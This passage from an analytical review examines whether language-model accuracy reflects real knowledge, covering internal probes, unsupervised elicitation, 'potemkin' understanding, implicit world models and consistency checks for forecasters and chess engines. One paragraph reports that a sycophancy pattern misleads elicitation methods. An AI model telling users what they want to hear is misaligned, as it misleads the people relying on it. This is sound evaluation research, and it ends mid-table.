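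Most of the improvement came from answering more often. GPT-3.5 declined 51.3% of questions with the ordinary prompt and 19.4% with self-paraphrasing, and it gained about nine wrong answers for every right one. A model that guessed more often would show the same pattern. GPT-4.1 is the best evidence for the method, since it gained 2.4 points in correct answers and only 0.2 in incorrect ones, but Faghih and colleagues describe the test as limited in scale. GPT-4o declined more often and gave fewer correct answers, although it was right more often when it did answer.

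A useful control would be a prompt that pushes the models to answer but doesn't ask for paraphrases. If it produced the same gains, the paraphrases would not have helped the models retrieve knowledge.

### Reading knowledge from internal states

Studies of a model's internal workings provide better evidence of latent knowledge. As a model processes text, each layer produces hidden states, which are lists of numbers that the next layer uses. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether an answer is correct. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) used a probe to test whether models have more factual knowledge than they express.

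The researchers asked three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had an LLM mark them as right or wrong, and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. They then paired right answers with wrong ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a score ranked the right answer higher. The "external" scores used only the model's output probabilities, either of generating the answer or of replying "True" when asked if the answer was correct. The "internal" score came from a probe trained on other questions.

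One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma-2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, and its generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. Its probability of replying "True" ranked five pairs correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

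The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four types of fact, with an average relative gain of 40%. (If the best external score ranked half the pairs correctly, a 40% gain would mean 70%.) The gap averaged 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so the amount of hidden knowledge depends heavily on the model.

In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 samples. How surprising this is depends on how many wrong answers there were. A random ranking would put the right answer first one time in six with five wrong answers, but only one time in 101 with a hundred. If the finding holds, best-case accuracy isn't an upper limit on knowledge, because a model can know an answer and still almost never give it.

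The same experiment also shows that best-case accuracy can greatly overstate knowledge. The models answered 21.2% of questions correctly with greedy decoding, and at least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44.3%. But when the probe chose among the samples, accuracy rose only to 23.7%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the right answers the probe missed may have been guesses.

Their definition of knowledge covers every paraphrase of a question, but sampling took so much compute that they used only one wording. The results therefore don't show whether rewording would have brought out the hidden answers. The compute required also kept them from testing larger models.

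### Is the knowledge really hidden?

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already present in the model's output probabilities. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logic problems and asked whether a conclusion followed from the premises. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%, because the conclusion followed in exactly half of the problems.

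But the model usually favoured "YES" more strongly when the conclusion was valid. In 89% of random pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger lead for "YES" over "NO". A probe ranked 96% of such pairs correctly, which is only a little better. The model's main fault was its threshold, since it favoured "YES" to some degree in every case. When Villuri and colleagues moved the threshold by a fixed amount, chosen on other problems, accuracy rose to 81%. Showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect.

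A paraphrase test could easily miss this ability. The model always answered "YES", even when Villuri and colleagues reordered the options, so it was perfectly consistent. Strict accuracy and best-case accuracy would both have been 50%.

Their results for larger models are better evidence that wording can mask an ability. They tested five models with different phrasings, answer labels and option orders. Across the 90 combinations that used meaningful labels, accuracy depended almost entirely on how far the prompt shifted the model's threshold for calling a conclusion valid, while the models' ability to rank valid conclusions above invalid ones changed much less. For Qwen3-4B, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was 10.7 points, and correcting the threshold reduced it to 2.2. Much of the prompt sensitivity on this task therefore came from a changing bias towards one answer.

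However, a misplaced threshold can't explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because they measured whether right answers ranked above wrong ones for the same question, and moving a threshold doesn't change a ranking. Villuri and colleagues also used only synthetic problems and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Their second objection is harder to dismiss. When they had models write their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. A probe may therefore detect what a right answer tends to look like, without relying on any knowledge of the fact. The short names in *Inside-Out* give a probe fewer of these cues than full sentences would, but they don't rule out this possibility.

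### Facts that models store but can't recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied much stronger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, without looking at their internal states. They tested whether each model had stored, or "encoded", 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave the model the article's text up to where the fact appears and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question about what came next. A fact counted as encoded if, on either task, more than half of the model's gradable answers, out of eight samples, were right.

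A fact counted as known only if the model met the same standard on all four ordinary questions about it. Two questions asked for the fact in the same direction as the article, and two asked for it in reverse. For example, a model might have to say which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and also where Oasis played its first gig.

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking first, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts. With thinking, that share fell to 11% or 12%. In models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not recalled without it, and a far smaller share of the facts that weren't encoded. This difference makes it unlikely that thinking mainly helped the models guess.

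Part of the gap between encoding and knowledge comes from how the two are defined. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing the fact only if it passes four. If it had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would seem to encode 99% of facts and know only 66%, even if the article's text didn't help it.

The pattern of failures is better evidence of a recall problem. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Most models also had more trouble producing answers to reverse questions, but the difference disappeared when they only had to recognise the answer among several options.

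Wording seemed to matter very little. In 104 statistical tests, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference between questions phrased like the article and more natural versions. Those tests compared distributions of scores, though, so they could miss changes on individual facts that cancel out, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Still, the results suggest that testers will find more hidden knowledge by changing a question's direction, supplying context or letting the model think than by paraphrasing.

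### Training a model on its own coherent labels

If an ability is latent, it should be possible to bring it out without teaching the model any right answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did this with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization, or ICM. They gave a model a set of unlabelled claims, such as proposed answers to TruthfulQA questions, and searched for the set of "True" and "False" labels that best fitted together according to the model. They scored each set of labels as

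U = α × P − I

P sums the log-probabilities that the model gives to each label when it sees all the other labelled claims. It is high when the labels seem to follow a single idea, such as truth. I counts the contradictions, such as two different answers to the same mathematics problem both labelled "True", and α sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts with a few claims, typically eight, labelled at random. At each step, the program picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labelled claims, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if U rises. If U falls, it sometimes keeps the change, but less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the finished labels.

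Training a model on its own labels gave results close to those from training on the correct labels. Llama 3.1 70B reached 90.9% on TruthfulQA with its own labels and 92.0% with the correct ones. The 8B version judged solutions to GSM8K problems with 77.0% accuracy using its own labels and 78.1% using the correct ones. On Alpaca, where the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, the 70B model scored 68.0% with its own labels and 65.5% with labels from human annotators. Before training, the models often did no better than chance on these three tasks, even with a carefully written prompt.

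ICM also brought out an ability that the human labellers largely lacked. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, people identified the man's post 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right 79.7% of the time, almost as often as when trained on correct labels (80.5%).

The method used no answer key, so the information that separated true claims from false ones had to come mostly from the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues suspected a mistake at first, so they removed the correct labels from the data file and reran the method. One of them also replicated the results with separate code. They also found that the model's own labels worked better than labels with the same number of random errors.

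This is strong, though qualified, evidence that a low score can hide an ability. The ability is judging answers, which can be easier than producing them. The starting models had no training in following instructions, so some of their poor performance may reflect confusion about the task. Llama's training data may also have included the benchmarks, which Wen and colleagues couldn't check. They say the data they used to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet was certainly new to the model. On average, that assistant matched one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

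ICM can only find a distinction that is already prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a test in which the better poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

A more worrying failure is when the labels follow the wrong pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) added other patterns to GSM8K to test whether methods of this kind would follow them instead of correctness. A pattern of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. A pattern in the punctuation usually cut accuracy by less than 5 points, and one in the verb tense by less than 2. On LIAR, a set of political statements, most methods labelled by political stance even when the prompt asked about factual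 correctness. Coherence alone doesn't identify knowledge, because labels can consistently follow something other than truth.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It defines coherence as the joint probability that a model assigns to its own behaviour across many contexts, and treats it as a way to prefer simple explanations over ones that only fit a few examples. The pretrained model determines what counts as simple, and therefore how well this works.

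ICM looks for coherence among labels for different claims, while a paraphrase test compares answers to different wordings of the same question. ICM's success shows that a model's judgements can contain more information than its accuracy score suggests, but not that answering only one of several wordings correctly is a sign of knowledge.

### Task demands and usable ability

Psychologists have long known that a child can fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The instructions may be too complicated, or the child may forget the start of a long question. They call these extra requirements task demands. The same argument applies to language models, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes it for small models in particular.

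Asking a model which of two sentences is better, as in the "every child has studied" example, adds a demand of this kind, because the model must understand the question as well as know the grammar. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* found that models' replies agreed less with their probabilities as the question moved further from predicting the next word. The paper concludes that failure on such a prompt isn't conclusive evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

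Villuri and colleagues report an extreme example. They asked Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, the model ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones only 3% of the time. A model that couldn't distinguish them would have been near 50%, so Qwen3-4B must have distinguished them but attached the letters the wrong way round.

The claim that accuracy understates ability needs this kind of positive evidence. Without it, anyone could blame any failure on the format of the test, and no result would count against a model. A single right answer among many wordings is weak evidence, for the reasons given above. A ranking far from chance, or an ability that appears after training that uses no correct labels, is stronger evidence.

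Even a real latent ability may be of little use if nobody can call on it reliably. Calderon and colleagues define knowledge in line with this view, so a fact that a model can recall only in a favourable context counts as encoded but not known.

Best-case performance matters more when someone can try many times and recognise success, as a programmer can with a good set of tests. Developers also need to know whether an ability is missing or merely hard to reach, because a missing fact calls for more training data, while an inaccessible one calls for better ways to use what the model has. Hidden knowledge can also be a safety problem. Gekhman and colleagues warn that it could surface unexpectedly and reveal sensitive information. Testers who ask each question only once could easily miss such knowledge.

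## Do a model's answers fit together across different tasks?

Someone who understands what a haiku is can define the form, write an example and spot a poem that breaks the rules. A paraphrase test usually covers only one of these tasks. A model that has memorised a good definition could repeat it for every rewording of "What is a haiku?" and still be unable to count syllables. Comparing answers across different tasks is a harder test of the concept, but the results are also harder to interpret, because a model can fail one of the tasks for reasons unrelated to the concept.

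### The same content in another language

Testing consistency across translations goes slightly further than testing it across paraphrases. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, based a test on the philosopher Gottlob Frege's distinction between what an expression refers to and how it presents it, which he called its sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but a person can know both names without realising they name the same planet. Someone who does realise this should answer questions about Venus the same way whichever name is used.

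Ohmer and colleagues measured this "multisense consistency" by having a model answer a set of questions, translate or paraphrase them, and then answer its own versions. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers mean the same thing. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, in five languages, first on simple facts and then on four benchmarks of language understanding. The model gave many conflicting answers, with paraphrases as well as translations, even when it only had to restate a fact.

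GPT-3.5 might simply be worse at German than at English. Ohmer and colleagues dealt with this partly by having the model write the alternative versions of the questions itself. They reasoned that if it can translate a question well, the two versions should mean the same thing to it, even if a human translator would disagree. In follow-up analyses, they checked how well it produced these versions, and they concluded that its understanding of a task depended on the form in which the task was presented.

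Accuracy in each language also helps separate the two explanations. If a model gets 90% of yes/no questions right in English and 70% in German, unequal skill alone makes its answers disagree on at least 20% of the questions. If they disagree on more than that, the model also got some questions right only in German.

### Why exams work for people

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. A student who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every example wrong in the same way, so a teacher can detect the mistake with a question or two.

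They make this precise by treating an interpretation of a concept as a function f. It takes any text relevant to the concept, such as a definition or an example, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. There is one correct interpretation, f*. People's possible interpretations, right and wrong, form a set F_h, and those of language models form a set F_l. A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts with this property:

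if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who judges all the keystone texts correctly must have the correct interpretation. Suppose people could misunderstand haiku in only two ways, by expecting 5-8-5 syllables or by accepting any three-line poem. A single 5-8-5 poem would then be a keystone, because both groups would accept it and only people who understand the form would reject it. A language model might correctly reject that poem but also reject every genuine haiku about the sea. No person makes that mistake, so a test made only of keystone texts would not detect it.

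A model has potemkin understanding if it judges every keystone text correctly but f ≠ f*. Each text it then gets wrong is a "potemkin", after the Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. Exams made for people are valid for models if F_l = F_h. (It would be enough for every model's misunderstanding to be one that people also have.)

Personality questionnaires work for people because people's answers to related items tend to fit together. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), which reviews this research, language models have endorsed both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", and their answers don't group into the traits the questionnaires are meant to measure.

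The definition is very strict if every wrong answer counts, because one mistake anywhere makes f differ from f*. People who understand a concept also make mistakes, so the distinction between competence and performance applies here too. The important questions are therefore how often models fail after passing a keystone and whether people would fail as often.

### Defining a concept and using it

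Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. For each concept that a model had defined correctly, it then had to classify examples, generate an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

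In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. Asked to complete a four-line poem, it ended the third line with "soft", where it needed a rhyme for "out". It then correctly said that the two words don't rhyme.

The overall "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The first is not a plain failure rate. A model that guesses will classify half of the examples correctly, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error to make 1 correspond to guessing. The models therefore classified about 27% of examples wrongly. (The conference version by Mancoridis and colleagues prints 0.44 for the overall classification rate, but the seven models' rates average 0.55.)

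The table gives the average share of wrong answers in each domain, in percent, with the doubling undone.

| Domain | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27 | 40 | 34 |
| Game theory | 21 | 71 | 42 |
| Psychological biases | 35 | 16 | 29 |

Game theory was the easiest domain to classify but by far the hardest to generate examples for, while the reverse was true of psychological biases. If the models lacked certain concepts, the same domain should be worst on every task. Task difficulty probably explains much of the pattern. For Pareto optimality, a model had to produce a three-by-three payoff table with a set number of optimal outcomes and sometimes no repeated numbers. Many people who understand the concept would need several attempts to do that. The overall editing rate also depends mostly on game theory, which supplied 630 of the 791 edits.

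For the biases, models had to decide whether Reddit posts showed, for example, catastrophising. The right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a model could be marked wrong on a post that experts might dispute. DeepSeek-R1 got 9% of the game theory examples wrong and 41% of the Reddit ones.

### Do people have the same gap?

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, argues that students often memorise definitions and pass exams without being able to apply what they learned. If so, a correct definition doesn't prove that even a person understands a concept, and failing to apply a concept after defining it correctly isn't unique to models. The post also criticises the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues do print failures that someone who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they chose those examples for that reason,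 so the examples can't show how often people would fail across the whole test.

This seems to me the most serious gap in the study, because the definition of a potemkin depends on what people can and can't get wrong. The LessWrong post is less convincing when it argues that the doubling inflates the results. It halves all three rates to correct for this, but the study doubled only the classification rate. In game theory, for example, Gemini 2.0 has a generation rate of 1.00 because it failed on all nine concepts.

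Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the objection about memorised definitions. In a simulation, they enlarged the keystone set by also requiring correct answers to several classification questions. They counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten more correctly. The larger set improved the results only modestly. But ten in a row is a demanding standard, because a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would meet it only 35% of the time.

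### Do models recognise their own examples?

A model that fails to apply a concept may have a mistaken but stable idea of it, or it may have no stable idea at all. To distinguish these, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model its own text and asked whether the text was an example of the concept. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* examines in more detail how writing and evaluating are related.

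They again doubled the share of mismatches, so 0 means the model always agreed with itself and 1 means it did no better than chance. They report a range of 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest overall score in their table is 0.03. GPT-4o scored 0.64, which means it disagreed with itself about 32% of the time. Such a model doesn't really have an interpretation in the formal sense, because f gives each text a single verdict and the model has given some texts two.

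Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. Their scores support this mainly for two models. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had mismatches in about 30% of cases, and the other seven models in less than 10%. Claude also had the lowest failure rates at generating and editing. DeepSeek-R1 had mismatches in only 2% of cases but failed 52% of its edits. For most of these models, incoherence can't account for the failures. A model that consistently misunderstood a concept would pass the consistency test, and so would one that understood the concept but couldn't meet the extra constraints.

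The third procedure starts from questions in the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU. When a model answers one correctly, it has to write five related questions, answer them, and grade its own answers. In one case, Claude correctly identified two people as second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers, correctly answered that they were third cousins, and marked the answer wrong. To catch models that mark every answer correct, the researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into its answer and grade the altered version.

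The average potemkin rate was 0.62, which corresponds to wrong grades on 31% of answers. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound because either the answer or the grade must be wrong whenever the two conflict, and the test misses cases where the model grades its own mistake as correct. This reasoning holds only if every conflict comes from misunderstanding the concept. A model can also misread a question, fail to insert a real error, or overlook an error that it deliberately made subtle.

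The LessWrong post points out that the two measures rank models differently. The reasoning models were more coherent than comparable ordinary models when judging their own examples, but DeepSeek-R1 had a higher rate than DeepSeek-V3 on this automated test (0.50 against 0.38). The automated test may partly measure how hard a model makes its own questions.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the Potemkin benchmark on 2026 models, but other researchers have tested related gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well a model judges whether an answer is acceptable with how well it lists all the acceptable answers. On one set of algorithmic tasks, with reasoning turned off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging. At listing, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower and Opus 0.08 lower. On numerical tasks, Opus had the larger gap, at 0.14 compared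 with 0.04 for GPT-5.1. Both models had a large gap on code.

People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to produce a complete list, so this gap alone is poor evidence that a model lacks a concept. The gap can also change between conditions. GPT-5.1's fell to 0.008 in another condition, where its score for listing rose from 0.67 to 0.98.

Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, tested whether models can recognise a correct definition. They took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each by removing a phrase or swapping some words. For example, they cut "of a neural network" from the definition of a hyperparameter. Most of the five models, which included GPT-5.2, detected the false versions well but also rejected many correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 was too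 lenient and often accepted a definition after identifying a problem with it.

A model that rejects nearly every definition will seem good at finding errors, so the results are clearer evidence of a bias toward rejection than of a lack of knowledge. The prompt may also be flawed, because the printed version has a place for the definition but none for the term. If the models had to judge a definition without knowing what it defined, rejecting a correct one would be less of a failure.

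*ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tests whether a model can apply one rule consistently. Each task shows a few examples of a transformation and then gives ten new inputs to transform. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten on 93.2% of tasks, but all ten on only 23.2%. Reviewers had checked that each rule could be inferred without ambiguity, so vague tasks are unlikely to explain the gap. But a model that infers a rule correctly can still fail to solve all ten, because each input is another chance to make an error in carrying out the rule.

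### Answers that have to fit one order

Some answers constrain each other so tightly that contradictions show up without a key. If a model puts event A before B, and B before C, it can't also put C before A. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, asked 12 models about every pair in sets of items that have an order in time or space. They drew each answer as an arrow from the earlier item to the later one, so a loop of arrows means a contradiction. They then arranged the items in a line that most of the arrows fitted and counted the arrows pointing backwards:

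inconsistency = backward arrows / (N(N − 1)/2)

N is the number of items, and the denominator is the number of pairs, which is 190 for 20 items. DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.05% (2 backward arrows) on a set of recent items and 9.5% (18 backward arrows) on a set of ancient ones. Finding the best possible line is computationally hard, so the researchers used an approximation, and the true figures may be slightly lower.

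Smaller models did much worse. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had an inconsistency score of 83.7% on the ancient items, and more than half of the smaller models' scores exceeded 50%. Confusion about chronology alone is unlikely to produce scores far above 50%, because if a model gives one stable answer for each pair, some timeline will always fit at least half of its answers. Such scores imply that the model often placed whichever item the question named first before the other. A model that always said "before" would score 100%. Much of the smaller models' inconsistency may therefore come from favouring one answer rather than from confusion about chronology.

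Lin and colleagues also gave models ten facts about a family of 11 people and asked for all the other relationships. They report an inconsistency of 1.96% for GPT-o4-mini and 13.7% for GPT-4o. But the ten facts determine every relationship, so by their own formula these figures are ordinary error rates.

### Is there a pattern in diagnostic reasoning?

Experienced doctors are thought to organise their knowledge in schemas, reusable patterns that link a type of illness to its typical findings and to the features that distinguish it from other illnesses. In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) looked for similar schemas in language models. He had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, diagnose 50 published cases under three prompts, which produced 750 written chains of reasoning.

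GPT-5.4 turned each chain into a graph. The nodes are items such as symptoms and possible diagnoses, and the links show relationships such as a finding supporting one diagnosis or counting against another. Patel, a physician, checked 30 of the graphs and found 98.4% of their links correct. He then scored the similarity of pairs of graphs from 0 to 1. Graphs from the same clinical group were about as similar (0.475 on average) as graphs from different groups (0.472). If models reused schemas, graphs for two lung cases should be more alike than graphs for a lung case and a skin case.

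Patel also compared different models' graphs for the same case. Their similarity was 0.488 when both models had the right diagnosis and 0.484 when both were wrong. He concludes that accuracy does not measure a dimension of reasoning that the graphs capture.

The similarity score is too weak to support that conclusion. After Patel shuffled the node labels, which made the content meaningless, the average similarity was still 0.466. Most of that comes from two parts of his score that are high for almost any two graphs. The pattern of link types has a weight of 0.35 and scores about 0.88, and the share of links that separate one diagnosis from another has a weight of 0.10 and scores about 0.98. Together they add about 0.41 to every comparison, whatever the cases are about. Overlap in findings and diagnoses contributes about 0.3% of the total.

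Patel reports this problem himself and repeats the analysis with content alone, which gives a similarity of 0.0021 within clinical groups and 0.0006 between them. Similarity was higher within groups for all 15 combinations of model and prompt, so there is some signal, but it is tiny. The content measure is also unreliable. When GPT-5.4 extracted a graph twice from the same text, the content similarity was only 0.43, and when Claude Opus 4.7 did the second extraction, it was about 0.13. Since two graphs of the same text have so little in common, graphs of different patients are unlikely to match.

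Patel doesn't compare the models with doctors either. Published teaching cases are often unusual, and two doctors' notes on different lung diseases might overlap just as little. Patel accepts that his results are evidence against schemas that this method can detect, not proof that the models lack schemas.

### The map behind the route

Researchers can measure more exactly how a model's answers fit together when they know the structure behind those answers. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models from scratch on routes through Manhattan. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "east" or "north". The models learned only to predict the next direction and never saw a map.

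The models did well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and 97% of the routes from a model trained on shortest paths were the shortest. But next-step accuracy can be high without any knowledge of the map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. Its failure to track the board shows only in longer sequences, when a column fills up.

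The mathematical basis is the Myhill-Nerode theorem. In systems like these, two situations are different only if some sequence of moves is legal in one and illegal in the other. That sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference. Vafa and colleagues derived two tests from this:

- **Compression.** Two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The model should allow the same continuations after both.
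- **Distinction.** Two routes lead to different situations. The model should allow continuations after one that it doesn't allow after the other, and these should match the real differences.

The compression test is a consistency test that compares routes instead of sentences. It checks whether a model treats two routes alike when they allow the same next steps. A model that treated every situation alike would pass perfectly, so the distinction test is also needed. In that test, precision is the share of the differences the model draws that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it finds.

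| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with varied distances | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each model's routes. Their method used real streets wherever it could and added false ones only when a route required them. The map from the random-walk model still included streets with impossible directions and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't explain the model's map.

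The models' weakness mattered in practice when Vafa and colleagues forced detours by replacing some turns with other legal ones. Replacing 1% of turns cut the shortest-path model's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and roughly a third of trips that long would include a detour, so the model seems to have failed on nearly every trip that had one. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half of the turns were detours.

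The two shortest-path models scored low partly because of their training. The test requires a model to allow every legal route, but these models were trained only on efficient ones, which did little to make them assign any probability to legal but wasteful turns. The test is fairer to the random-walk model, which distinguished different situations almost perfectly but still failed to treat equivalent ones alike about half the time.

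Some of that failure may depend on the choice of cut-off. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%, so a change from 1.1% to 0.9% would count as a change in the model's map. They also tried other cut-offs and rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that avoids such thresholds.

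They found the same contrast in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved all of their three-person seating puzzles when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about which further statements were allowed, and its compression score was 0.21. GPT-4 could therefore solve the puzzles without consistently tracking what the clues implied.

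### From orbits to forces

In a 2025 follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a model on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in solar systems that were not in its training data. Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' paths, by describing orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton then explained those orbits with a force that also applies to other problems. The researchers wanted to know whether their model had learned this force or only how to predict orbits.

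They tested this with an "inductive bias probe", which trains the model a little further on a small dataset that fits a proposed theory, then checks how it extrapolates to new cases. A model that has learned the theory should treat two inputs alike if they share a state under the theory, and should usually treat them differently if they don't. They repeated this with many small datasets because a model can extrapolate from a single one in several legitimate ways.

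When the orbit model was trained to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a law of gravity that made no physical sense and that changed with the set of solar systems used. In the board game Othello, models tended to treat two different positions alike if both allowed the same next moves. As in the disc-dropping game, the models had learned which moves were legal next but not the position that made them legal.

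Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to the design of the orbit model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model started training with no information about which positions were close together. It never fully learned this, and a model that can't tell distances can't work out a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to make the model more stable. It then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it began to represent Newton's forces.

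The short memory is a substantial hint, because Newton's laws need only the current position and the one just before it. But the result shows that the original failure doesn't reveal a general limit of this kind of model. It also makes the probe harder to interpret, because a model can fail the test for one theory and still be coherent. For example, a model that predicts orbits by fitting ellipses has a coherent account of them but would fail a test for Newton's forces. The stronger evidence against the original model is that its implied law changed from one sample to another, which wouldn't happen with a single coherent theory. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether models had made the leap from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

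## What can consistency tell us when there is no answer key?

We can't score a forecast for accuracy until the outcome is known, but we can check whether it contradicts another forecast before then. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster that puts the chance of a candidate winning an election at 50% and the chance of someone else winning at 70%. These should add up to 100%, so at least one is wrong, though nobody knows which.

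The size of the contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. If the best possible estimate of the candidate's chance is p, the first forecast is off by |0.5 − p| and the second by |0.7 − (1 − p)|. These two errors add up to at least 0.2 for any p, so at least one forecast is off by 0.1 or more. There is no such minimum when the forecasts are consistent. A forecaster that gives 50% for both questions passes the check even if the candidate has almost no chance.

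A contradiction can also cost the forecaster money. Suppose it pays $0.50 for a ticket worth $1 if the candidate wins, and $0.70 for a ticket worth $1 if anyone else does. Exactly one ticket pays out, so it loses 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues turn this idea into a measure, the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. They use a standard logarithmic rule for the bets. If a is the forecast for an event and b the forecast for its negation, then

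violation = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The violation is 0 when a and b add up to 1. It is 0.043 for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7, and 0.010, the threshold for counting a failure, for 0.5 and 0.6. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, which is as far from 1 as the total for 0.5 and 0.6, but their violation is 0.057. The first forecast leaves an 11% chance that the event won't happen and the second gives only 1%, a much bigger disagreement than between 50% and 60%.

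### Systems that people can't grade

Checks like these are most useful for a system that is better at its task than the people examining it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) begins with chess, where programs have long been stronger than any person. People can see that a program wins, but they usually can't tell whether its evaluation of a single position is right. But the rules guarantee that certain pairs of positions have the same value. For example, if a player has only one legal move, making it can't change who should win.

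Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, which scores a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). The table shows how often its scores for two equivalent positions differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
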